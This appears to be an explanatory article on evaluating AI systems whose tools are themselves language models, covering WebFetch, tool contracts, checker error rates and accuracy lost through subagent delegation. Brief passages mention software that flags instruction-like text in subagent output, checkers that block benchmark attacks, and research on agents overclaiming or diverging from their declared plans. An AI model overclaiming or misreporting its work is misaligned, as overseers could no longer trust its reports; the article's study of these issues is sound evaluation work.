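# Evaluating AI systems whose tools are themselves language models

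## What a model-backed tool is and why it looks like ordinary code

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot look up today's prices, query a database or send an email, so developers connect it to tools, which are pieces of software that the model can request by name. A tool can be a calculator or a search engine, for example. Some tools contain a second language model. Such a tool might read a web page and answer a question about it, compare a claim with its source, or carry out a whole subtask and return a result.

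The *caller* is the language model that runs the task and decides which tools to call (many papers write "orchestrator"). A *model-backed tool* uses a language model to write all or part of its reply, while an *ordinary tool* runs conventional code. A *subagent* is a model-backed tool that takes several steps in its own context before it replies. A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment.

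The caller reaches model-backed tools and ordinary code through the same interface, which is a large part of why these systems are awkward to evaluate. Programmers expect a function to return the same output for the same input and to report an error when something breaks, but a model-backed tool isn't guaranteed to do either.

### The tool-calling loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop for applications that run on Claude, the company's family of language models:

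1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes.
2. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a structured request: the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends back the original messages, the model's request and the tool's output.
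5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, or stops for some other reason such as a length limit.

The model only writes a request. A program acts on the request and returns text. Anthropic states that "Claude never receives your implementation". The model gets the schema and the result, whether the implementation is a line of arithmetic or another model with a long prompt.

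*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) writes the same loop as three equations. Let $c_t$ be the caller's context at turn $t$ and $\pi$ the language model. The paper assumes one tool call per turn to simplify the notation.

$$(r_t, k_t, x_t) = \pi(c_t)$$

$$o_t = E(k_t, x_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t)$$

In the first line, the model produces text $r_t$, a tool name $k_t$ and arguments $x_t$. In the second, the executor $E$ (the program that carries out calls) runs the tool and obtains an output $o_t$. The third line appends all of this to the context, from which the next turn starts. Whatever happens inside $E$ reaches the caller only as $o_t$.

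For a subagent, the executor starts a second model. Write $m_k$ for the subagent's instructions. Then:

$$\pi^{(k)}(\cdot) = \pi(m_k \oplus \cdot), \qquad c_0^{(k)} = x_t$$

$$E(k, x_t) = r_T^{(k)}$$

The second model starts with its own instructions and a fresh context that holds only the caller's arguments. It then runs the same three-line loop, perhaps with its own tools, until its last turn $T$. The executor returns only the text of that turn. In a tool that makes a single model call, such as a summariser, the first turn is also the last. Piriyakulkij and colleagues define $\pi^{(k)}$ over the caller's own language model but note that a different one can replace it.

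Developers have a good reason to build tools this way, because language models reason less well as their context fills up, and a subagent keeps its intermediate work out of the caller's context. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared using subagents with loading the same instructions into the main context on 64 long tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of agent skills. For the stronger models, subagents lowered the peak context length on more than 80% of tasks. They also used substantially more text overall, since the caller has to repeat to each subagent whatever that subagent needs to know.

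Real products differ from the equations in small ways. Anthropic's guide to its agent-building kit, *Subagents in the SDK*, describes a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the caller's whole conversation instead of a fresh context. Subagents also run in the background by default, so the first tool result may be only a notice that the work has started, and the report arrives some turns later. The software also scans a subagent's final message for text that resembles instructions. It can insert a backslash or add a warning line before the caller reads the message, so $o_t$ is not always exactly $r_T^{(k)}$.

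### A model under a function's name

Software kits make it very easy to turn a model into a tool. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* gives an example that takes a few lines of code. The developer defines a model called "Summarizer" with a one-sentence instruction to summarise the supplied text concisely. A method named `as_tool` then turns it into a tool, `summarize_text`, for a second model called "Research assistant". The tool's description is identical to the summariser's instruction. Neither the name nor the description indicates that a model will do the summarising.

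Microsoft's *Agents as tools* says that, for the outer agent, calling an inner agent is no different from calling `get_weather()`. The framework supplies the name, the description and the input parameter, and the outer agent gets back a text response "just like any tool result".

A weather lookup is also the stock example of a tool that behaves like a function. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) describes a conventional function call as a contract between deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input. It describes a tool as a new kind of contract, between a deterministic system and a non-deterministic agent. Under that description, only the caller is unpredictable. The agent might call the weather tool, answer from memory or misunderstand what the tool is for, but the tool itself behaves the same way each time. A model-backed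 tool can also return different outputs for the same input.

### WebFetch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes a widely used tool of this kind called WebFetch, which looks things up on web pages. According to Anthropic's current tools documentation, for most pages Claude writes a question, a separate model call reads the page to answer it, and Claude receives that answer instead of the full text.

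An earlier version of the same documentation, Anthropic's *Tools reference*, describes the mechanism in more detail. The caller supplies a web address and a prompt describing what to extract. A program fetches the page, converts it to Markdown if it is HTML, and cuts it off at a fixed number of characters if it is large. A small, fast model then runs the prompt on the remaining text, and its answer goes back to the caller. Anthropic called the tool "lossy by design" and noted that when the model reports that a page does not mention something, the reason may only be that the prompt did not cover it.

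In version 2.1.287 and later, for users who sign in with a claude.ai account, the caller can pass the address and the question to a built-in subagent named `web-fetch`, which calls WebFetch, reads the page and sends back the answer. By default the subagent runs on whichever model the alias "haiku" currently points to (Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models), or on the main conversation's model if that one is unavailable. Without the subagent, the caller uses WebFetch directly, and the model that Claude Code keeps for background tasks reads the page. Two people who ask the same question about the same page may therefore get answers from different models, depending on how they signed in or what their administrator allows.

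A tool's name doesn't show whether it is model-backed. WebFetch is, but Anthropic also offers developers a similarly named tool through its API that is an ordinary one. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, it retrieves the full text of a page, and the calling model analyses that text directly.

### A research assistant with three tools

Suppose a user asks a research assistant by what percentage a town library's loans grew from 2024 to 2025. The library's annual report, which is on the web, gives 412,000 loans for 2024 and 463,500 for 2025. In a footnote, the library notes that the 2025 figure includes e-book renewals, which it had not counted before. The assistant is a language model whose tools are a page reader much like WebFetch, a calculator and a claim checker.

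| Tool | Kind | What the caller writes | What runs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page reader | Model-backed | The report's address and "What were total loans in 2024 and 2025?" | A program that fetches the page, then a small language model | "412,000 in 2024 and 463,500 in 2025." |
| Calculator | Ordinary | (463500 − 412000) / 412000 | Arithmetic code | 0.125 |
| Claim checker | Model-backed | The report's address and "Loans rose 12.5% from 2024 to 2025." | A language model that compares the claim with the page | "Supported." |

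The assistant tells the user that loans rose by 12.5%. Both figures behind this percentage are in the report, and the arithmetic is right. But the assistant doesn't mention that part of the rise comes from a change in what the library counts. It isn't obvious which component is at fault. The caller sent a narrow question, the page reader answered only that question, and the claim checker accepted a sentence that matches the numbers on the page.

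### What the interface hides

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, write every component of a system as a function with parameters:

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the input, $Y_i$ is the output, and $\Theta_i$ contains numerical settings and text. For a language model, the text is the prompt, and the numerical settings include the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of each word is. In a tool call, the caller writes $X_i$ and receives $Y_i$ but is not shown $\Theta_i$, including which model produced the output and what prompt and temperature it used.

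The instructions given to the reading model can greatly affect what the caller receives. In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Shilkov (2025) observed WebFetch at run time in October 2025 and recorded the instructions sent with the page to the reading model, then Haiku 3.5. They capped quotations at 125 characters and required different wording for everything outside quotation marks. A caller that asked for the exact text of a long contract clause would have got a paraphrase of most of it, and could not have learned of the rule from the tool's two inputs, `url` and `prompt`. These details are a year old, and Anthropic can change any of them without changing those inputs.

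With the page reader, the caller also does not write all of $X_i$. The tool converts the page's text, may truncate it, and adds it to the input. Shilkov found a cut at 100 kilobytes. The caller receives the same sentence whether the library's footnote was beyond the cut and never reached the reading model, or the model received the footnote and left it out.

Functions are meant to hide their implementation. With a calculator, this makes no difference to the caller, because arithmetic fixes the correct output and any correct implementation will return it. But when a model-backed tool answers a question about a web page, there are usually many acceptable replies, some that include a footnote and some that leave it out. Which one the caller gets depends on the tool's hidden model and prompt.

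Ordinary tools can also report failure explicitly. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application marks the result with an `is_error` flag and includes a message, for instance that the weather service is unavailable. A model-backed tool can use the same flag when it has a technical failure, but a fluent wrong answer does not trigger it. A wrong reply in the expected format with no error message is a *silent error*. WebFetch could produce silent errors before version 2.1.212. Anthropic records that when the service behind the reading model was overloaded, the error text could reach Claude as if it were the page's content.

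### Compound AI systems

The general name for such arrangements is "compound AI system". *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog, defined this as a system that tackles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". (A retriever searches a collection of documents.) *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, credits the post with the first use of the term. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs".

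Zaharia and colleagues argued that the best results increasingly came from systems rather than single models. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. They also argued that systems can use fresh data, offer tighter control over behaviour and allow developers to spend more or less per answer.

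Their definition covers more than systems whose tools are language models. One of their examples, AlphaGeometry, is a compound system that pairs a language model with a symbolic engine for checking deductions in geometry, and that engine is ordinary code. They also distinguish systems in which conventional code decides what happens next from systems in which a model does. In the research assistant, a model decides, and two of its three tools are also models.

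### Component tests, system tests and traces

Zaharia and colleagues observed that the success rate of a spam filter is easy to track, but it is much less clear how to track an agent that does the same job with a variable number of steps and outside calls. Evaluators have three main ways to track such an agent.

A *component test* examines one tool or model by itself, on inputs the tester chooses. For the page reader, the tester would collect pages, write questions with known answers and count how many the reader gets right. The reader would pass this test on the library question as the caller phrased it.

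A *system test* gives the whole assistant a complete task and scores the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) calls this result the "outcome" and separates it from anything the agent writes about it. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Because model outputs vary, evaluators run each task several times. For the library, the test counts 12.5% as correct if whoever wrote the answer key missed the footnote.

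The third way is to read the *trace*, the record of every logged request, reply and action in a run. Reading it can reveal that a score is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by the test's definition of success because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. In the library's case, the trace would show that the caller asked for two totals, but not how the library arrived at them.

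How much a trace shows depends on where the logging stops. The caller's own context is a poor substitute for a trace because it lacks everything that happened inside the tools. In Claude Code's terminal, the user can press Ctrl+O to see what Claude asked the tool about a page and the answer it received. With Anthropic's agent kit, logging can go further. The kit labels each message from inside a subagent with the identifier of the call that started it, so a developer can log steps that the caller never saw. For the library's report, an evaluator would also need the text that the reading model received to tell whether the program cut the footnote off or the model dropped it.

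## Testing the tool on its own

Whether the page reader in the library example should pass a component test depends on what its developer built it to do. If its job is to answer the question exactly as the caller worded it, the reply was fine. If its job includes passing on anything that changes what the answer means, it failed, because it left out the footnote about e-book renewals. A tester can't score the tool until someone has written down which job it is meant to do.

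### A contract for one tool

A *contract* specifies the inputs a tool expects and the requirements its reply must meet. A model-backed tool can give many acceptable replies to one request, so the developer has to define what makes a reply acceptable. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls for something similar in tests of coding agents, which often grade a program against a single reference solution and so penalise equally good alternatives. It proposes that test designers declare which behaviours are required and which are incidental to the reference. The page reader's reply must include the two totals, but the wording around them is incidental.

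A contract for the page reader might look like this:

| Part | Terms | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted inputs | One public web address and one question, for pages up to a stated length | Send pages just under and just over the limit |
| Promised content | Every fact that answers the question, any note on the page that changes its meaning, and a word-for-word quotation for each | People compare the reply with the page, and code searches the page for the quotations |
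| Permitted refusals | Only pages that need a login or fail to load, always with the error flag and a reason | Send pages that should trigger a refusal and similar ones that should not |
| Finding nothing | Either "the page does not state this" or "not found in the part that was read", with the length of that part | Delete the answer from a page, or move it beyond the cut |

The last row tests for false reports that information is missing, a known weakness of WebFetch. The tester can use pairs of pages, one with the answer and one with the answer deleted. A tool that returns "not found" too readily fails on the first page, and a tool that always produces an answer fails on the second.

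Requiring quotations makes it easy to check part of what the tool is supposed to do. LOTUS, a system for running language models over database tables, lets developers choose between an operation that turns each record into free text and one that returns only passages copied from the source (Patel and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic Operators*). A simple text search can confirm that a passage is in the source, though not that it is the relevant passage or that nothing is missing.

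A checker's verdicts need to be defined just as carefully. In *FREA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested tools that judge whether a proposed chemical reaction is feasible, and they first had to define "feasible". Under their definition, the proposal must list every substantive reactant but may leave out routine components such as solvents and catalysts, and reasonable conditions must exist that give the product in one step, in a form a chemist can isolate. Yu and colleagues limit what a checker may assume because, if it could assume any missing reactant or any extreme condition, almost every reaction would be feasible and the verdict would carry no information. The library's claim checker has no such definition of "supported", which could mean that the numbers match the page or that the page justifies the comparison between them.

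### Schema checks and content checks

A schema check confirms that a reply has the right fields and that each field holds the right type of value, but it can't catch wrong values in a correctly formatted reply. Suppose the page reader returns two whole numbers, labelled as loans in 2024 and loans in 2025. If the reader swaps the figures or invents both, the reply still passes. The check is worth having because a malformed reply can crash the next step.

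Research on planning shows that an output can have the correct form but the wrong meaning. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) covers a system that turns a planning problem in ordinary language into a formal description that planning software can run. The evaluation separately counts the outputs that could be parsed, those that had valid syntax and those that the planner could solve. Some outputs had valid syntax but did not match the intended task. Even an output that the planner can solve may describe a different problem from the one intended.

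Stricter automatic gates also miss some errors. In the pilot study of *VReAct* (2026), the system failed on one question even though every intermediate answer was present, non-empty, of the right type and grounded. The only error was in how the answers fitted together, which none of the system's gates could detect.

Developers sometimes use another language model to check the content. The checker prompt in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) lists conformity to the output schema and completion of the task under separate criteria, and the checker may pass a result only if it meets all four of the prompt's criteria. The checker is itself a model-backed tool, so developers have to test it too.

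### Different measures for different roles

Samani and Atkeson (2026) argue in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that what to measure depends on the model's job and the form of its output. A tool that plans and a tool that checks plans can need different tests even when they run on the same model.

| Role | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Checker with a yes-or-no verdict | False-acceptance rate (share of bad items it accepts) and false-rejection rate (share of good items it rejects) |
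| Checker that gives scores | How well its scores agree with human ratings of the same items |
| Planner | Share of its plans that are valid |
| Reader | Share of required facts it omits, and share of its statements that the source does not support |

Samani and Atkeson have no separate entry for readers, so the last row adapts their measures for a model that writes specifications, where the tester traces each statement to a source and looks for omissions and contradictions. If the library contract requires the two totals and the footnote, the page reader omitted one of three required facts and made no unsupported statements. Describing a reader requires both numbers, because a tool can avoid unsupported statements by returning nothing and avoid omissions by returning the whole page.

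They also advise recording each output before any other component acts on it. In their main example, a planning experiment, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first attempts were valid. The count rose to 88 after a loop in which an exact validator sent faulty plans back for revision, so the higher figure measures the planner and validator together.

### The GPT-4 plan checker

That experiment comes from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). The model it used, GPT-4, is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any checker. The task was Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a planner must move blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a second GPT-4 prompt judged it. If the verdict was "invalid", GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. Valmeekam and colleagues then checked the final plan for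 each of 100 problems with VAL, a conventional program that determines exactly whether a plan works.

| | Checker accepted | Checker rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid plans | 38 | 7 | 45 |

The checker was right 61 times out of 100. For someone who wants to run only the accepted plans, the more useful number is the share of those that are valid. If $p$ is the share of valid plans before the check, $a$ the false-acceptance rate and $r$ the false-rejection rate, then the share after the check is

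$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 55/100$, $a = 38/45$ and $r = 1/55$, the share of accepted plans that are valid is 54/92, or about 59%. The hundred checks stopped seven bad plans and rejected one good one, raising the share of valid plans by four percentage points. Samani and Atkeson point out that whether this is worthwhile depends on what a check costs and how much harm a bad plan does.

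The false-acceptance rate of 84% needs a caveat, because the checker helped select its own test items. The loop stopped once the checker accepted a plan, and it went through 3.48 plans per problem on average. GPT-4 therefore wrote about 348 plans, but the table covers only the last one for each problem. The checker rejected the other 248 or so. If all of those rejections were correct, the false-acceptance rate over everything it judged was 38 out of 293, or 13%. If none were correct, the rate stays at 84% and the false-rejection rate rises to 82%. We can't tell from the published counts where the true rates fall between these extremes. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a later Blocksworld test in which a model accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%).

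The formula's result also depends heavily on $p$. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, takes 2% as a realistic share of fakes at a publication venue. It reports a false-alarm rate of 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even if the model caught every fake, about 88% of the citations it flagged at that venue would be genuine. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake citations, that share would be only about 13%, so the problem would be easy to miss.

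### Current models as checkers

Checkers have improved a great deal at Blocksworld. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Self-checking raised the share of solved problems from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% that the same loop reached with an exact validator. Wrong acceptances were still the most common error. The gain also depended heavily on the checker's prompt. On a harder set of problems, a prompt that told the model to check each action's preconditions and work out the resulting state raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Without these instructions and the definition of the puzzle's rules, accuracy reached only 57.5%. The result of a component test therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested.

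Blocksworld has a few exact rules that fit in the prompt, but chemistry does not. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra their written definition of feasibility and compared the models' verdicts with those of expert chemists on 751 reactions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of feasible reactions accepted and the share of infeasible reactions rejected, so a coin toss scores 50%. Averaged over four kinds of reaction, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.0% and GPT-6 Astra 65.7%, which was competitive with specialised chemistry tools. But when the infeasible reactions came from planning software, where a checker would be most useful, the two models accepted roughly half of them.

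*VerifierBench* (2026) found the opposite problem, with checkers that were too strict. Nineteen models wrote code to check the work of AI agents. Their checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers blocked all of the benchmark's attacks but accepted only 23% of correct work. A developer can't tell whether a checker built on a current model is too lenient or too strict without measuring both rates.

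An imperfect checker can still be useful. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The checker's choices raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the checker achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

### Sampling test inputs from real calls

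Checkers' scores also vary with the source of their inputs. *Input shift* is the difference between the inputs in a component test and those the caller sends. Yu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 had a balanced accuracy of 76.1% on reactions that other language models edited to make them infeasible, but 61.8% on reactions generated automatically by five methods. Chemformer, a specialised chemistry model, scored 71.6% on proposals from planning software and 49.8%, no better than chance, on the automatically generated reactions. No tool was best on every source. A developer who tested only on automatically generated reactions, the easiest to produce in bulk, could pick the wrong tool for screening real proposals.

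A test can also give the tool a reference answer, which a claim checker in a live system rarely has. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human labels on 92.2% of 720 samples when its prompt included a reference answer, and on 80.8% without one.

In a tool-using system, the caller writes the arguments, and it may leave out things the tool needs (the next section covers this). It also decides when to call. Samani and Atkeson describe an optimiser that asks its language model for suggestions only when its own search stalls, so all the evidence about the model comes from stalled searches. A caller that uses its claim checker only for doubtful claims will send it harder cases than a tester would think to write. The remedy is to take test items from real calls:

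1. Log each call in full. For the page reader, this means the address, the question and the exact text that the reading model received.
2. Draw calls at random. If some important kinds are rare, draw more of them, record the probability of selection, and weight each result by the inverse of that probability.
3. Save the inputs, including a copy of each page, so that the next version of the tool faces the same test.
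4. Ask people to label each item according to the contract, without seeing the tool's reply. Give some items to two people.
5. Run the tool, compare its replies with the labels, and draw a new sample whenever the caller's model or prompt changes, because a different caller writes different requests.

The labels are the expensive part. Suppose a claim checker's true false-acceptance rate is 10%, and the developer wants to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

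$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

But these must be 138 *false* claims. If one in ten claims in real calls is false, people have to label about 1,380 calls to find that many, which takes 115 hours at five minutes each. Running the checker on those calls would cost less than $85 at the 4 to 6 cents per reaction that Yu and colleagues paid.

Human labels can be unreliable too. For *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two people independently judged whether agents had kept to their stated plans in 100 traces, and they agreed on 71. When labelers disagree this often, a difference of a few points between two checkers is weak evidence that one is better. A more precise contract can help, because some of the disagreement comes from an unclear question.

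### Database operators with an accuracy guarantee

Some developers of database software avoid most of the human labelling by promising something narrower. LOTUS has a filter that takes a condition in ordinary language, such as "this court opinion reverses a lower court", and returns the records that meet it. Patel and colleagues define the correct result as whatever a strong reference model would return if it read every record. Since that is expensive, a small model does most of the work:

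1. The small model gives every record a score for how likely it is to meet the condition.
2. The system draws a sample of records, and the reference model labels them.
3. From the sample, the system chooses an upper and a lower threshold.
4. Records at or above the upper threshold pass and records below the lower one fail. The reference model decides the rest.

The user sets a target for recall, $\gamma_R$, and for precision, $\gamma_P$. Recall is the share of the reference model's positives that the filter returns, and precision is the share of returned records that the reference model would also accept. The guarantee is

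$$\Pr[\text{precision} \ge \gamma_P \text{ and recall} \ge \gamma_R] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability comes from the random sample. If the user repeated the whole procedure many times with $\delta = 0.05$ and fresh samples, at least 95% of the runs should meet both targets.

Patel and colleagues reported that LOTUS's guarantees held across repeated trials. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, found otherwise in 1,000 trials on each of 42 benchmarks. With targets of 95% and $\delta = 0.05$, LOTUS missed its targets more often than it should on 90.5% of the benchmarks. In its median result, the lower of precision and recall was 60%. Marchant and colleagues aren't neutral, since they built a competing system, ACTIS, and they rewrote part of LOTUS to run faster. But they have released their code, and they point to specific flaws. For example, LOTUS estimates its uncertainty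 from the variation within the sample. If the few highest-scoring records in the sample are all positive, there is no variation, so LOTUS calculates no uncertainty even though the short streak may be luck. They did not establish how much each flaw contributes to the missed targets.

Two systems, ACTIS and the earlier BARGAIN, had no certified violations. BARGAIN tests each threshold with a kind of bet. In its simplest form, the stake starts at 1 and changes with every new label:

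$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (Z_i - m)\bigr)$$

Here $Z_i$ is 1 if the small model agreed with the reference model on record $i$ and 0 if not, $m$ is the target, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the system fixes before it receives that record's label. If the true agreement rate is below $m$, the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The system accepts a threshold only when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$. It can check the stake after every label and stop at any time, whereas each extra check of an ordinary confidence interval makes a false pass more likely.

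Even a sound guarantee covers only agreement with the reference model. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, make this visible in the formula they use to compare four such systems:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Gamma(1 - Q)$$

$\Gamma$ is the share of records that the small model settles, and $Q$ is the share of those on which it matches the reference model. Every record that goes to the reference model counts as correct by definition. If the reference model is right about 90% of records and the filter agrees with it on 95%, the filter's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The guarantee also doesn't correct for a badly worded condition. It applies only to totals over one fixed table, so a filter can meet it while missing every record of some rare kind, and it doesn't cover records added later. A page reader gets new questions on new pages all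 day, so its developer would have to keep sampling. Programs that chain several operators need a further step to combine their guarantees, which a later section covers.

The same statistics would work with people in place of the reference model, and the guarantee would then concern their judgement, but this would take a lot of human work. On one set of 10,000 medical papers, the small model was so good that with ideal thresholds it would have needed no help from the reference model. ACTIS still sent 15% of the papers to the reference model, mostly to prove that the thresholds were safe. Human experts would have had to read about 1,500 papers for a single condition.

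## What is lost between the request and the reply

A subagent can answer its request correctly and still leave the caller with a wrong answer for the user. The caller has the user's whole task in its context and condenses part of it into a request. The subagent may then read dozens of pages and condense its findings into a reply. Neither model can see the other's context, so anything the request or reply leaves out is lost unless the caller asks again. In the library example, the caller didn't mention that it meant to compare the two years, and the page reader didn't mention the footnote.

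### The same model with and without a subagent

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured how much accuracy this arrangement costs. They gave four models short lists of factual questions about the publication years of books, the ages at which laureates won the Nobel Prize, countries' GDP growth rates, and the launch years of award-winning products. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each model worked in four setups:

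- **No tools:** the model answers from memory.
- **Direct search:** the model searches the web and opens pages itself.
- **Forced delegation:** the caller can't search, and its instructions tell it to send each question to a subagent that can.
- **Optional delegation:** the caller can't search either, but it may answer a question itself if it knows the answer.

The caller and its subagents always ran on the same model, and the search tools were the same everywhere, so a weaker model inside the tool can't explain any loss.

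Some questions were about facts from before the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. Others were about later facts, such as books published in 2026. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over models and datasets.

| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Direct search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
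| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Putting a subagent between the model and the search engine lowered average accuracy only slightly on older facts, but by 9 to 11 percentage points on newer ones. The effect varied widely. Forced delegation did worse than direct search in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, and better in 10. GPT-5 had the largest losses. On growth rates for 2025, it scored 0.89 with direct search, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with either kind of delegation. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models with direct search and the least accurate with forced delegation.

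Some of the gap may come from how the experiment limited searches. For a list of four countries, a model with direct search could make eight searches and open twelve pages, divided as it liked. A delegating caller could make eight subagent calls, each with two searches and three page visits. This doubled the total, but no subagent could make more than two searches on a difficult question. A model that searched directly could also read all four growth rates from one table, whereas four subagents would each have to find that table.

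### False details in the request

One of the books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but the user's list gave only the title. GPT-5 sent its subagent a request for the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The subagent returned 2015, which is the right year for the song, so a component test would count the reply as correct.

Callers often add details like this to their requests. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the type of work, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its requests about older books. This usually helps. For example, when a caller added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, the subagent found the right book. But the details come from the caller's memory, which doesn't cover books published after its training ended. The types GPT-5 specified under forced delegation were right for 93% of the older books and 6% of the 2026 books.

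Models that search directly make bad guesses too. Whenever Claude Sonnet 4.5's first search query for a 2026 book named a type of work, the type was wrong, though the model got 90% of the years right. Stojanovska and colleagues explain that a wrong guess does less damage when a model searches for itself, because it can still see its earlier assumptions and the search results. A subagent sees only the request and may treat the guess as part of the task.

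In another case, the subagent's search results contradicted a false detail in the request, but its reply left that evidence out. GPT-5 asked for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel came up three times in the search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

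This is a kind of input shift that grows with time. Testers who sample real requests about older books will find the added details mostly accurate. The same caller's requests will get worse as new books appear, although neither model has changed.

### Retrieval failures that the reply leaves out

Many websites turn away automated visitors with a 403 ("Forbidden") error. In the experiment, this happened on 13% of page visits with direct search, 17% with forced delegation and 20% with optional delegation. On questions where such an error occurred, models with direct search still answered correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for forced delegation and 52% for optional delegation. The comparison is imperfect because different questions hit errors in each setup. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model that receives the error directly can try another source, whereas the error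 reaches a delegating model only if the subagent's reply mentions it.

In one run, the caller told its subagent to take a growth rate from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the page, and the subagent didn't report this. The caller then sent more requests that hit the same block.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested an obvious remedy on the 2025 growth rates by telling subagents to report every page they couldn't open. With forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy went up by 0.09, to 0.44. With optional delegation, it went up by 0.08, to 0.51. Each gain closed about a sixth of the gap to direct search. For gpt-oss-120b, the same instruction coincided with a fall from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation and from 0.73 to 0.64 with forced delegation. There were only 30 lists of questions per condition, so changes of this size are close to the margin of error.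 Still, either unreported errors are only part of GPT-5's problem, or asking for a report isn't enough to fix them.

### Correct replies that the caller overrules

A caller can also receive the right answer and discard it. A gpt-oss-120b subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The caller put the year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

Callers questioned or rejected only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct replies, far too few to account for a loss of 9 to 11 points. More often, they immediately sent the same task out again, doing so after 6.4% of correct replies about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. Repeating a task wastes calls and gives the system another chance to return a wrong answer.

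The experiment's prompts may have encouraged some of this distrust. They described the subagent to the caller as a specialist in "answering factual questions" but didn't mention that it could search the web. If the reply is a year with no source, the caller has little reason to prefer it to its own memory. Telling callers to accept every reply would be a poor fix, because subagents make mistakes, for instance when several books share a title.

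Stojanovska and colleagues also told GPT-5 and Qwen3 not to repeat web searches in slightly different words. The share of repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen3 but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

### File reviews, where subagents help

Delegation looks much better when the task is to read a lot of material. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, each with one to four planted defects. In a controlled experiment, three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6 each did five such reviews 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with subagents prohibited, for a total of 600 runs under each condition.

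| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (at least one file untouched) | 342 | 195 |
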